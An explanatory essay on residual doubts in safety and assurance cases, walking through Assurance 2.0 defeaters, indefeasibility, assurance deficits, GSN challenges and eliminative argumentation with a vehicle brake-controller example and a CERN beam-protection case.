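# Residual doubts in assurance cases: recording known weaknesses and showing that they pose negligible risk

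## Assurance cases and the doubts they leave

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some critical property, usually safety but sometimes security or reliability. A case about safety is called a safety case. *The future of goal-based assurance cases* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra) notes that most regulations and guidelines for critical systems require a documented case. Companies write them for nuclear reactors, railways, aircraft and medical devices. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026, as quoted in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), describes the argument as a "reasoned, auditable artifact", which has to state its assumptions as well as its evidence.

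An assurance case contains an argument, which a file of test reports lacks. DO-178C, the guideline for software in commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives, and a developer who follows it shows that the project has met them. Someone who writes an assurance case has more freedom in choosing methods, but must explain why the results show that the system is safe. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the demand for such an explanation to the 1970s. In the 1990s engineers began to organise the explanation as a tree of claims supported by evidence. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI, have since developed a stricter form of the method, which they call Assurance 2.0. Most of the terms below are theirs.

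An assurance case sets out the reasons for believing that a system is safe, but those reasons must already be in the design, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) point out in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*. Developers write the case, ideally while they are still designing the system, to satisfy themselves that it is safe and to show why. Evaluators then review the case. They try to understand the main reasons for believing its conclusion, closely examine the parts that worry them, and sometimes commission their own analyses, but they do not rebuild the argument or check every page.

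The review ends with a decision on whether to deploy the system in a particular setting. Bloomfield and Rushby want evaluators to close with a "sentencing statement" recording how they understood the system, how they judged the case and what they decided. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which concerns a case that Google DeepMind wrote for AI models, says that reviewers should ideally decide for themselves where a case is weakest before they read the developers' opinion.

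### A small case: the vehicle controller

Suppose a company has built a controller that brakes a vehicle when something blocks the road. The controller reads the distance ahead from three sensors and works as long as at least two of them do. The company has also put the software through static analysis, in which a tool examines a program without running it and tries to prove that certain errors, such as division by zero, can never occur. The tool found a proof for most of the program. It raised an alarm wherever it could not decide, and human reviewers looked at each alarm and dismissed them all as false.

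The top claim, which the company wants to show is true, is that the controller is safe to use in this vehicle. A claim is any statement about the system or its surroundings that can be true or false, and an argument step connects a parent claim to the subclaims that support it. Here the first step divides the top claim over two hazards, which are ways the controller could cause harm. The subclaims are that sensor failures will not prevent the controller from braking correctly and that software errors will not either.

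Those two subclaims do not yet establish the top claim, because there may be a third hazard. An outsider might, for instance, be able to send the controller false readings by radio. So the step needs a side-claim, which is a condition that must hold for the step to be sound. In this case it is that the company has found all the hazards and has considered them in combination as well as one by one. If W is the side-claim, S₁ and S₂ are the subclaims and C is the parent, the step amounts to

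(W and S₁ and S₂) implies C.

A step of this form is deductive because anyone who accepts everything on the left must accept C. Many assurance cases contain weaker steps, which Bloomfield and Rushby call inductive, where the subclaims only suggest the parent. They want deductive steps wherever possible because, they argue, an inductive step always leaves some doubt unstated. Writing down the side-claim turns a vague unease about the step into a statement that someone can support with a hazard analysis or dispute, though it doesn't rule out a third hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that such conditions are often the main source of the doubt that remains at the end.

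The claims at the bottom of the tree rest on evidence, meaning observations, measurements or analyses of the system. The whole case then looks like this.

| Part of the case | In the controller example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The controller is safe to use in this vehicle |
| Side-claim | The company has found all the hazards and considered their combinations |
| First subclaim | Sensor failures will not keep the controller from braking correctly |
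| Evidence for it | A design that needs only two of the three sensors; service records in which one spare sensor has been enough |
| Second subclaim | Software errors will not keep the controller from braking correctly |
| Evidence for it | The results of the static analysis; the reviewers' notes on every undecided alarm |

What people measure is rarely exactly what they want to know, so Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, split the use of evidence into two steps. The first supports a claim about "something measured", here that the tool analysed the code and reviewers judged every undecided alarm false. The second infers from this a claim about "something useful", here that the software will not stop on an error of the kinds that the tool looks for.

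Their example of how the two can differ comes from wartime. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft, and had counted the bullet holes in those that returned from combat. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines 1.11. Because every aircraft in the count had survived, the holes showed where an aircraft could take damage and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore gave the now famous advice to put the armour where there were no holes, rather than on the fuselage, as the count seemed to suggest.

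Good evidence should also tell a claim apart from its opposite. One measure of this, which the codebreaker I. J. Good devised during the same war, is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ],

where P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true, and P(E | not C) the probability of seeing it if C is false. When the two are equal the logarithm is zero and the evidence has no weight, however much of it there is. "The system passed N tests" comes close to this. Almost any system will pass N tests in the end if nobody minds the failures along the way, so Bloomfield and Rushby would replace the statement with one about N successes in a row and no failures.

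### Defeaters

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument may be wrong. The word comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who distinguished two types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, though the claim may still be true.

If an engineer finds the log of a test drive on which the controller's software divided by zero and stopped, she has a rebutting defeater for the claim about that software. If she finds instead that a colleague changed the software after the static analysis, she has an undercutting defeater. The analysis covers only the old version, so the company can't rely on it for the new one, even though the change itself doesn't suggest that the new version contains an error.

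Writers on assurance classify defeaters differently. Charles Weinstock and his colleagues added a third type, the undermining defeater, for challenges to evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby counted inadequate evidence as undercutting in 2020, but they later adopted the third type and applied "undercutting" only to argument steps. The Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used standard for drawing assurance cases, has only the other two types, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). Two types are enough for the controller if "undercutting" covers weak evidence as well as weak steps.

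*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that safety engineers have always questioned their own arguments, though often without writing the questions down. The reason to search for doubts deliberately and document them is that people building an argument for a system tend to interpret the evidence in its favour. Bloomfield and Rushby compare searching for defeaters, which threaten the argument about a system, to searching for hazards, which threaten the system itself.

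Many defeaters prove unfounded when examined. The engineer may find that her colleague changed only the comments in the program, which don't affect how it runs, so the old analysis still holds. If the colleague changed the code itself, the company has to repair the argument, in this case by running the analysis again. To resolve the defeater raised by the log of the failed test drive, the company must correct the software itself. The company can also leave a defeater in place and openly accept it because its risk is insignificant, which makes it a residual doubt.

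### Why doubt does not reach zero

Ideally, the company would refute or repair every defeater and not need that last possibility. This is difficult partly because some uncertainty is in the world itself, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, nobody can know beforehand how many heads will come up, however much they know about the coin. The number of sensors that will fail on a given trip is uncertain in the same way.

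Uncertainty about the world, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from incomplete knowledge. Someone who tosses an unfamiliar coin doesn't know whether it is fair, which is a second reason to be unsure about the number of heads. The dismissed alarms are also an example, because the program either contains an error at one of those places or does not, and the company lacks conclusive evidence as to which. In practice the two kinds of uncertainty mix, since the company may also be mistaken about how often its sensors fail. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that spending more money will reduce both kinds but eliminate neither. A fourth sensor could fail too, and a second team of reviewers could repeat the first team's mistake. Eventually the company has to settle on a level of confidence that is worth its cost.

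No feasible amount of testing is enough for the most critical systems, although the first public reaction to a major failure is often that the developers did not test enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the arithmetic for commercial aircraft. Under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, catastrophic failures should be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire life of all aircraft of a type. Over that life, a modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, so the tolerable rate is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

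Suppose a system has run for n hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it. The best prediction is that it has about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing. (One way to derive this is to treat all failure rates as equally likely at the start. After n hours without failure, the rate r has probability density n·e^(−nr), and the chance of another n hours without failure is e^(−nr), which averages to one half over that density.) A 50% chance of running for the next billion hours without failing therefore requires a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

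Aircraft do get certified, and their safety record is good. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers start with some confidence in the system. If they are already 95% confident that it has no critical faults, then n hours without failure support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours. They also initially need assurance only for the first few months and the first few aircraft, and the hours those aircraft fly then count as further evidence. On this reasoning, some 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate.

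The saving depends on the 95% figure, which the tests cannot supply. It comes from knowledge of how the engineers designed, built and checked the system, and the assurance case is built from that knowledge. Any doubt about the case is therefore also a doubt about the prediction. Mathematical proof does not avoid this problem. The computer scientist Cliff Jones, a pioneer of proofs about programs, stressed that a proof can at most show that a program satisfies its specification; mathematics cannot settle whether the specification does anything useful.

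Since some doubts will remain, the company needs a way to tell the serious ones from the trivial. The usual yardstick is risk, which combines the likelihood of a harmful event with its severity. When both are numbers, risk is their product:

risk = likelihood × severity.

A fault that occurs every week but only lights a warning lamp may carry less risk than one that occurs once a decade and disables the brakes.

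The controller case leaves two doubts open. The design allows for the loss of one sensor, but a second could fail on the same trip. One of the alarms that the reviewers dismissed may have been real.

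## What makes a doubt residual

The company can't refute its doubts about a second sensor failure or about the dismissed alarms. It may leave them in its assurance case only if they count as residual.

Bloomfield and Rushby gave the most recent definition in a December 2025 report. They define residual doubts as "explicitly marked defeaters" that the people building a case "have been unable or have chosen not to eliminate or fully mitigate". This alone would admit any defeater, even a known fault in the brakes, so Bloomfield and Rushby also require the doubt's risk to be below a threshold for concern. If the risk is above the threshold, the company can't call the defeater residual and has to remove it or reduce its risk.

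### How the definition developed

In their 2020 manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby mentioned residual doubts without defining them. They wrote that the important thing was for people to know about these doubts, examine them and make a conscious decision about them.

In the May 2024 revision of their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby define residual doubts as potential defeaters that they are "unable to eliminate or mitigate". The dismissed alarms fit this wording badly, because the company could do more about them. It could buy a tool that finds more proofs automatically, or check the code with a second kind of analysis, but it has decided the improvement isn't worth the money.

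The later wording covers such decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby already used it in the August 2025 revision of their 2024 paper, where "have chosen not to" first appears alongside "unable". The word "fully" also includes doubts that someone has reduced but not removed. If a second reviewer checked every dismissed alarm, a mistake would be less likely, and the remaining doubt would be the residual one. The later wording reflects cost more openly than the older definition, but it is also easier to abuse, since a company can say "we chose not to" about almost anything.

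The December 2025 report keeps the wording but changes the name to "residual concerns". Bloomfield and Rushby explain that they needed the word "doubt" to mean one minus the probability that a claim is true, so someone who is 97% confident in a claim has a doubt of 3%. A residual concern is a statement about what may be wrong, and it means the same as a residual doubt in the earlier texts.

A footnote in that report also lets people record concerns that they cannot link to any part of the argument. For example, an experienced engineer might feel uneasy about the controller without being able to say why. Recording such a concern is probably better than forgetting it, but it is hard to see how it could meet the condition on risk. Nobody can estimate the likelihood and severity of an undescribed event, and the footnote gives no method for doing so.

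### What a residual doubt is not

The company could respond in several ways to the worry that a second sensor could fail, and most of these responses do not produce a residual doubt.

When an engineer first asks whether one spare sensor is enough, she has an uninvestigated doubt. Developers can accept many such doubts while they are building the case, but not at the final evaluation, because nobody yet knows whether each one is trivial or fatal.

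The defeater is that a second sensor failure would keep the controller from braking correctly. If she investigates and finds that the controller already brings the vehicle to a safe stop whenever it loses a second sensor, the defeater is false and she has refuted it. If the controller has no such function and the company adds one, the defeater was true of the old design but doesn't apply to the new one. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a defeater addressed.

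A doubt about a braking controller becomes residual if it is confirmed and the company changes nothing because double sensor failures are so rare that their risk is insignificant. A residual doubt can therefore be correct. In this example, everyone involved knows that the controller may not brake if a second sensor fails.

The company could also write down an assumption, a claim that the argument uses without supporting it. Here it would be that no more than one sensor fails on any trip. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss this choice for a system that can withstand two faults. Its developers can assume that there will never be more than two and attach a probability to the assumption, or they can attach a defeater to the argument step, stating that the step ignores the case of three or more. The logical gap is the same either way, but Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the defeater because it acknowledges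 the problem more openly. This seems right, because a reader can easily take "no more than one sensor fails" as a description of the system and pass over it, but is less likely to pass over "two sensors may fail".

Restricting the scope changes the top claim. The company might claim only that the controller is safe on trips of less than two hours that begin with all three sensors working. The evaluators have not approved the controller for longer trips, so nobody has accepted the risk of those trips. The restriction leaves less time for a second failure, but it raises a new doubt about whether drivers will respect the limit.

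Weakening a claim works in a similar way. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example using safety integrity levels, a scale from 1 to 4 with higher levels demanding more of a system. A team that is 90% confident that its system reaches level 3 might, with some further modelling and assumptions, be 99% confident that it is better than level 2. The team is more confident because it is claiming less, and its doubt about level 3 is as large as before.

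Finally, a residual doubt differs from a residual risk because it is a statement rather than a quantity. If the company sells ten times as many vehicles, the expected number of accidents rises, but the statement that a second sensor may fail stays the same. Risk can also remain when nobody doubts the argument. For example, even if it were certain that the top claim was true and the controller missed at most one obstacle in a million, some vehicles could still hit something.

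*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will probably be sunny. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, she can add that she is 95% confident in the forecast. That figure describes how far to trust her forecasting, not the chance of sun. The residual risk in the top claim is like the chance of rain that the forecast already allows for, while a residual doubt is like a reason why the forecast itself may be mistaken.

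### Where a doubt can lie

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by their place in the argument. If every step is deductive, the steps fit together and all the premises are true, then the top claim must be true. So if the top claim is false, at least one of those conditions has failed. Software can check whether the steps fit together. That leaves a step that isn't deductive, evidence that doesn't establish its claim, or a reasoning step that is deductive in form but doesn't hold for this system. (They use the same division to put an upper bound on the total doubt.)

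The possibility that a second sensor fails raises a doubt about deductiveness. The argument shows that the controller brakes correctly when all three sensors work and when one has failed. Its conclusion that sensor failures will not prevent correct braking doesn't follow, because the argument leaves out the trips on which two or three sensors fail. The side-claim that the company has found all the hazards may hide a similar gap, which would be harder to assess because nobody can look up how often an unidentified hazard occurs.

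The dismissed alarms raise a doubt about evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby argue for recording such doubts separately, even though the company has already judged how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim. Small doubts can get lost when they affect many pieces of evidence in the same way. A reviewer's note on a single alarm may look convincing, and the company may lower its confidence only slightly to allow for human error. But if the reviewers were in a hurry, the same weakness affects every note. Recording one residual doubt about the whole practice of dismissing alarms keeps that weakness from being overlooked.

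Other doubts about evidence are too serious to leave as residual. In one example from the manifesto, developers thoroughly checked their test oracle, which is whatever testers use to judge whether a test result is correct. But they checked it against the previous version of the system, and the requirements have since changed slightly. The developers need new evidence for the changed requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the old check has no value as evidence for them, because its result would have been the same whether or not the oracle handles the changes correctly.

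Bloomfield and Rushby call the remaining kind an interior doubt. It concerns a reasoning step between the evidence and the top claim, and they distinguish two forms. In the milder form, people believe the step is right but find its written justification unconvincing. For instance, the company analysed its programmers' source code, but the vehicle runs machine instructions translated from that code. The only justification given for treating the two as equivalent is that the translating program is widely used. Writing a better justification would be best, but in some circumstances the company might record the weakness as a residual doubt.

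In the more serious form, someone suspects that the step is wrong. The company reasons that one spare sensor is enough because sensors seldom fail together, but an engineer notices that all three sit behind the same pane of glass, which could mist over. Bloomfield and Rushby require the company to investigate and eliminate this doubt rather than leave it as residual. The only reason they give is that the consequences could be serious if the doubt turned out to be true.

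Serious consequences can't be the only reason for the rule, because they could also follow from leaving out a second sensor failure. When an argument leaves out a case, the rest of it still stands. The controller brakes correctly on all trips with no more than one failed sensor, and the company can estimate how many trips that excludes. When a step in the argument is wrong, the evidence below it may no longer support anything above it. Service records of sensors failing one at a time don't show what happens when the glass mists over. The company must also estimate the risk before it can call a doubt residual, and it would have to base that estimate on the same understanding of the sensors that the engineer has just questioned.

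If the company investigated her suspicion, it might find that a heater keeps the glass clear, in which case she was wrong, or that the glass does mist over in certain weather and at a known rate. The misting would then be a missing case like the second sensor failure, and presumably the company could ask whether its risk is small enough to accept.

How well the rule works depends on people being honest about what they think. The same doubt can be described as "the justification is unconvincing" or "the step may be wrong", and only the first description allows the team to do nothing. A team close to a deadline has a reason to choose the first.

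Barrett and colleagues suggest that these categories may not cover every doubt, at least in safety cases about advanced AI. They propose a fourth category, contextual doubt, which covers external factors that the developer cannot control but significantly affect safety. They relate it to the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate safely. For the controller, a contextual doubt might be that cities will install roadside radar that interferes with its sensors. They describe their analysis as preliminary.

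The original three categories seem logically sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby use "the system" to include its surroundings, and one of their examples of a residual doubt is that advances elsewhere could make a cryptographic key too short to be secure. In an argument about the controller, the radar would be a missing hazard and so a doubt about deductiveness. But someone who checks an argument step by step on the day of approval may not think to ask what could change afterwards, so a fourth category would still be useful as a reminder. The proposed wording needs care, because a doubt about something that "significantly" affects safety can be residual only if it is also very unlikely to come true.

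### Indefeasibility

The aim of an Assurance 2.0 case is an indefeasible justification, one for which no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby take this standard from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. It also tells developers and evaluators when they can stop. A case can meet the standard and still contain doubts, and the manifesto's reasoning for this comes down to three premises:

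1. The people responsible have searched thoroughly for doubts and examined every doubt they identified.
2. They have made a conscious decision about each one.
3. None of the doubts that they left in place would change the verdict.

The first premise depends on how thoroughly the developers searched for doubts. A case that lists three residual doubts is no better than one that lists thirty if its developers spent only an afternoon looking. In the manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby write that indefeasibility is lost when there "may be doubts that we do not know about". Taken literally, this would disqualify every assurance case, since there may always be such doubts. The word "credible" presumably makes the standard achievable. Evaluators need good reason to think that the search would have found the doubts that matter, but they don't have to exclude every conceivable surprise.

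The second premise rules out doubts that someone noticed and then forgot. Two companies might sell identical controllers, but one has examined double sensor failures and accepted the risk, while the other has never discussed them. The vehicles are equally safe, but only the first company can have an indefeasible justification for saying they are safe, because the standard applies to the reasons for a decision rather than to the system itself.

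The third premise is harder to interpret. It could mean that the verdict would stay the same even if the doubt were true. The second sensor passes this test, because everyone already accepts that it could fail and the evaluators would approve the controller anyway. The dismissed alarms fail it, because evaluators who learned that the software divides by zero at a particular line would surely tell the company to fix it before selling the vehicle. This doubt can be residual only on a weaker reading, which requires the verdict to stay the same given the present chance that the doubt is true.

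Bloomfield and Rushby must intend something like the weaker reading, since alarms that human reviewers have dismissed are among their standard examples of residual doubts. Yet in December 2025 they described indefeasibility as meaning that "no credible new information would change the assessment". Discovering that one of the alarms indicated a real error would change the assessment, so the alarms are compatible with indefeasibility only if such a discovery is too unlikely to count as credible. The claim that a doubt "would not change the decision" therefore often includes an estimate of probability, even in a case without numbers.

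### Does the method ignore the doubts that matter?

Bloomfield and Rushby raise an objection to their own method. They set the residual doubts aside when judging whether an argument is sound, and if it passes, they are confident that the system has no critical faults. But residual doubts are reasons to suspect that such faults exist, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that they gain this confidence by "ignoring the remaining doubts and defeaters that could possibly expose their existence".

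The reason for treating residual doubts differently from other defeaters is practical. Soundness is a yes-or-no judgement, and an argument with any open defeater would normally not be judged sound. If residual doubts counted like other defeaters, no case could pass until its authors had removed every doubt, which is impossible.

A practical reason is not yet a justification, and in the 2024 paper Bloomfield and Rushby accept that they owe one. When they ignore residual doubts, they assume that the consequences are insignificant, and they write that they "thereby incur an obligation to justify this assumption". For each doubt, the people building the case must show that

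(likelihood of being wrong to call it residual) × (its worst possible consequences)

is below the threshold for concern. The likelihood in this expression is the chance that the company has misjudged the doubt. For the second sensor, it is not enough to report that double failures are rare. The company must also consider whether its records could be misleading, perhaps because they come from newer vehicles or a milder climate, and how bad the outcome would be if they were.

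The argument is not circular, because it does not assume that the residual doubts are negligible. It establishes that the system is safe if they are negligible, and a separate risk assessment has to support that condition.

The weakness is in how the risk is checked. Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment but doesn't seem to supply a method for it. For now, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a best-efforts review by experts, and they concede that the consequences of some doubts are very hard to determine. For the alarms, the company may be able to do little more than collect statistics on how often human reviewers make this kind of mistake. An argument with strict rules for every step can therefore end up depending on a judgement with far looser rules. Reviewers should probably spend more time on that judgement than its few lines in the document suggest.

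### Who decides what would change the decision?

Another objection is that the meaning of "would not change the decision" depends on whose decision it is, so the same doubt could be residual for one party and disqualifying for another. A company that has already paid for a production line will probably tolerate more doubt about its vehicle's controller than a regulator would, and the regulator may tolerate more than the people who cross the road in front of the vehicle.

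People inside one organisation can disagree in this way too. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers were seriously concerned about how the O-rings that sealed its booster rockets would behave in the cold. The managers relied on numerical estimates of risk that left out much of the uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the disaster as a warning against unjustified precision. It also shows that people who know the hardware can consider a doubt serious enough to stop a launch when those who give the order do not.

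Bloomfield and Rushby don't discuss this objection directly, but parts of their method bear on it. They suggest that evaluators declare in their sentencing statement that they have actively explored doubts, considered their own biases and identified what evidence could prove them wrong. An evaluator who has done this isn't simply adopting the company's view of which doubts are small. Because the case lists the residual doubts openly, an evaluator can also identify any they disagree about and explain why.

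Reviewers won't necessarily agree. The safety researcher Patrick Graydon has argued that people may misunderstand a case written from a perspective different from their own. Bloomfield and Rushby are less pessimistic, and hope that clear arguments and good tools will help reviewers reach a consensus. They also accept that standards vary. Assessment differs between nuclear power and civil aircraft, and whether a minor warning from an analysis tool matters can depend on local policy.

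A justification is therefore indefeasible only relative to a particular decision and a particular threshold for concern. This is less of a problem if both are settled before anyone classifies doubts, because the developers then can't move the threshold to fit the doubts they have left. For the controller, the decision is whether to deploy it, and the evaluators make that decision. If the company considers the dismissed alarms negligible but the evaluators would refuse approval because of them, the alarms are not a residual doubt.

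## How doubts are recorded in the case

The evaluators can disagree with the company about the dismissed alarms only if they can find that doubt in the assurance case. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to record it. Engineers usually draw an assurance case as a diagram, with a node for each claim, argument step and piece of evidence. In Assurance 2.0, anyone who doubts part of the argument adds a node that points to it.

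### One doubt from start to finish

Suppose an engineer is uneasy about the alarms. The case infers from the reviewers' verdicts that the software will not stop on an error of the kinds the tool looks for, and she attaches a doubt to that inference. The doubt can at first be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here", but someone later has to investigate it and either dismiss it or sharpen it into a specific defeater.

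She settles on "At least one of the dismissed alarms was real". If she had written instead that the reviewers might have made a mistake, the defeater would be true of any reviewers, and no investigation could refute it.

The team records its investigation as a subcase, a small argument beneath the defeater. If the team finds a real error, it has confirmed the defeater and the company must correct the software. The team can then mark the defeater as addressed and keep it as a comment. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend also describing the original problem and its solution, because later readers will otherwise see an objection to an argument that no longer exists.

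If a better tool proves that none of the flagged lines can fail, the team has refuted the defeater. The team can record this with a second defeater that attacks the first one or part of its subcase. The second defeater must add something new, because answering "an alarm was real" with "no alarm was real" only restates the original claim. A refuted defeater can also stay in the case as a comment for anyone who later has the same doubt.

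The team may also find neither an error nor a proof. The company can then mark the defeater as residual (the 2024 report calls it a residual risk) and explain in writing why its likelihood and impact make the risk tolerable.

### True, false and unsupported

An unresolved doubt affects every claim above it in the diagram. Each claim has one of three values: true, false or unsupported. These values describe the state of the argument, so a claim can be correct and still unsupported. People assign the values at the bottom of the diagram, and the following rules determine the rest.

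| Part of the argument | Value or effect |
|---|---|
| Assumption | True |
| Claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
| Claim about something measured | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim about something useful | True if the evidence strongly favours it, unsupported if the evidence is neutral, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it (provided that the claims beneath it are true) |
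| Parent claim of any other ordinary step | True if all its subclaims and any side-claim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Ordinary defeater that is true or unsupported | Makes the claim it challenges unsupported |
| Ordinary defeater that is false | No effect |
| Residual doubt | Counts as a false defeater |

As soon as the engineer attaches her doubt, the claim that the software will not stop on an error becomes unsupported, and so do the subclaim about software errors and the top claim. The case is now open, meaning it isn't ready for a final verdict. A doubt has this effect even if it is trivial or nobody has investigated it yet. A reader has to look at the defeater itself to find out whether the team has confirmed it or has not yet investigated it.

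A false subclaim leaves its parent claim unsupported, but not necessarily false. The argument step establishes only that the parent is true if everything beneath it is true. For instance, even if the software can stop on an error, the vehicle may still be safe because a second computer takes over. Concluding that the parent is false because a subclaim is false is the mistake logicians call "denying the antecedent".

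When the company marks the defeater about the alarms as residual, the defeater's value changes from unsupported to false, and the top claim becomes true again. "False" here means only that the defeater no longer blocks the argument. Refuting the defeater would have had the same effect on the argument, although nobody has learned anything new about the code. The defeater about the second sensor also counts as false, even though everyone knows that a second sensor can fail.

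Everything then depends on the written justification, and people have to judge whether it shows that the risk is tolerable.

They can do so only if they see the residual doubts. Clarissa/ASCE, the software tool for Assurance 2.0, lets readers hide defeaters, partly because some people think evaluators should review the finished argument on its own. Bloomfield et al. quote their colleague Shankar, who says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Hiding defeaters is reasonable when they have been refuted, but less reasonable when they are residual, because the argument would then look complete while leaving out the trips on which two sensors fail.

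### Why not write an assumption?

The company could get the same top-level result by assuming that every dismissed alarm was false and attaching a probability of, say, 97% to that assumption. Assumptions count as true, so the top claim would be true as well.

Bloomfield and Rushby value the openness of a defeater, but there is also a practical difference under the 2024 rules. The company justifies an assumption by showing that it is credible, whereas justifying a residual doubt requires showing that the risk is tolerable. To do that, the company has to consider what happens if the doubt is correct, which a probability of 97% doesn't take into account.

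Bloomfield and colleagues similarly argue against having reviewers tick a box beside each step they find convincing. A reviewer can use a defeater and its subcase to explain what is wrong with a step, but can't do so by leaving a box empty. Their tool therefore treats every step as sound until someone attaches a defeater. The disadvantage is that a step nobody has read looks the same as one a reviewer has carefully approved.

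### Assurance deficits

Other engineers prefer to keep doubts out of the main argument. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues complain that safety cases become long and rambling because people include anything that might bear on safety. They propose linking a safety argument, which contains only claims about the system and how it deals with its hazards, to a separate confidence argument, which explains why anyone should believe the safety argument. Small black rectangles on the diagram, called assurance claim points, show which part of the confidence argument belongs to each link in the safety argument.

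The confidence argument has to deal with assurance deficits, which are gaps in knowledge that prevent complete confidence. Its authors must show that they have good grounds for each link, that they have identified the deficits and that the remaining deficits are acceptable. For the last part, Hawkins and colleagues provide a template with two possible reasons:

- Significant evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist.
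- The rest of the safety argument does not depend much on the missing knowledge.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate both with an insulin pump. A word processor might have corrupted the pump's design document. They answer that nobody has reported such a fault in the program, and that tests of the finished pump would reveal a mistake in the document. The second answer is stronger because it would hold even if the word processor were faulty.

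The company can't easily give the second kind of answer for its dismissed alarms, since nothing else in its case shows that the software never divides by zero. It would have to argue instead that a real error is unlikely. The template allows this because it requires only one of the two reasons. But in the text, Hawkins and colleagues ask experts to judge both how likely the claim is to be false and how much its being false would damage the safety argument.

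This measure of severity differs from the one in Assurance 2.0, which requires the company to consider the worst real-world consequences. The two measures often agree, but a deficit can undermine much of an argument about a minor hazard, or little of an argument about a deadly one.

The term "assurance deficit" also covers fewer cases than "residual doubt". It fits the alarms, because the company doesn't know whether one of them was real, but it fits the second sensor badly. The company knows that the controller may not brake after a second failure, and its argument doesn't cover those trips.

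### Challenges in the Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers using the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) can record objections as "dialectic challenges", following the rules in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *GSN Community Standard* (2021). An engineer draws a special arrow from the objection to the part of the diagram it challenges. The arrow can also point to another arrow, so the engineer can dispute the connection between two claims without disputing either claim.

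According to Bloomfield and colleagues, this notation has no value between true and false. A large X marks a refuted claim, and experts decide how much of the rest of the argument the refutation affects. The team writing the case also decides whether to keep the challenges in the finished version. This choice may help when an argument is still changing a lot, but it apparently allows the team to accept a doubt and then leave it out of the version that evaluators read.

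### Eliminative argumentation

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed eliminative argumentation, a method in which doubts form the main argument. They based it on the philosopher Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal to establish a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. The user starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute each reason for believing that claim.

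Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a newly installed electric light, which could be faulty because of the bulb, the switch or the wiring. An electrician who rules out all three has shown that the light works. In Assurance 2.0, this reasoning needs an "exact" defeater, which states the precise opposite of the claim it challenges. The claim is then true if the defeater is refuted and false if it is confirmed.

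The argument works only if the list of reasons is complete. In the example, the electrician has overlooked that the bulb may work today but wear out soon. Eliminative argumentation therefore needs a claim similar to the side-claim that the company has found all the hazards.

The method's advantage is partly psychological. BlackBerry QNX, a software company, explains in a white paper that the method asks an engineer to argue that the system is unsafe, and so makes good use of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour one's own argument.

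Confidence grows as the team eliminates doubts, and the team can measure its progress by the fraction of identified doubts it has eliminated. This fraction is useful for planning work but a poor guide to safety. If the team has eliminated eight of ten doubts, one of the remaining two could still be a known fault in the brakes. The fraction can also discourage the team from looking for more doubts, because finding an eleventh would lower it from 8/10 to 8/11, even though the team would then understand the system better.

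### The CERN case

Most published assurance cases are small examples invented to explain a method. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* (Millet, Diemert and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger one about the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring-shaped particle accelerator at the research organisation CERN. Unstable particle beams can badly damage the machine, so a protection system must detect the instability and divert the beams into a large block of graphite within 400 microseconds.

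Four safety engineers wrote an eliminative argument about the protection system in roughly three months, with about 92 days of work. The argument has 509 nodes, including 146 claims and 105 defeaters. One claim is that when the beams lose their permission to run, the part that removes them will be notified within 100 microseconds. Four defeaters list ways something could block, delay or otherwise interfere with that message. Part of the answer is that the permission is itself a signal, so if the transmission lines are damaged, the signal disappears and the system removes the beams.

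Ten of the 105 defeaters exposed risks that nothing in the system mitigated, and CERN's experts confirmed that all ten were valid. The engineers marked a defeater they could not resolve as residual if the doubt was considered acceptable and as undeveloped if no resolution was available. Millet and colleagues do not report how many of the ten belong to each group, so they could be mostly accepted risks or mostly unsolved problems.

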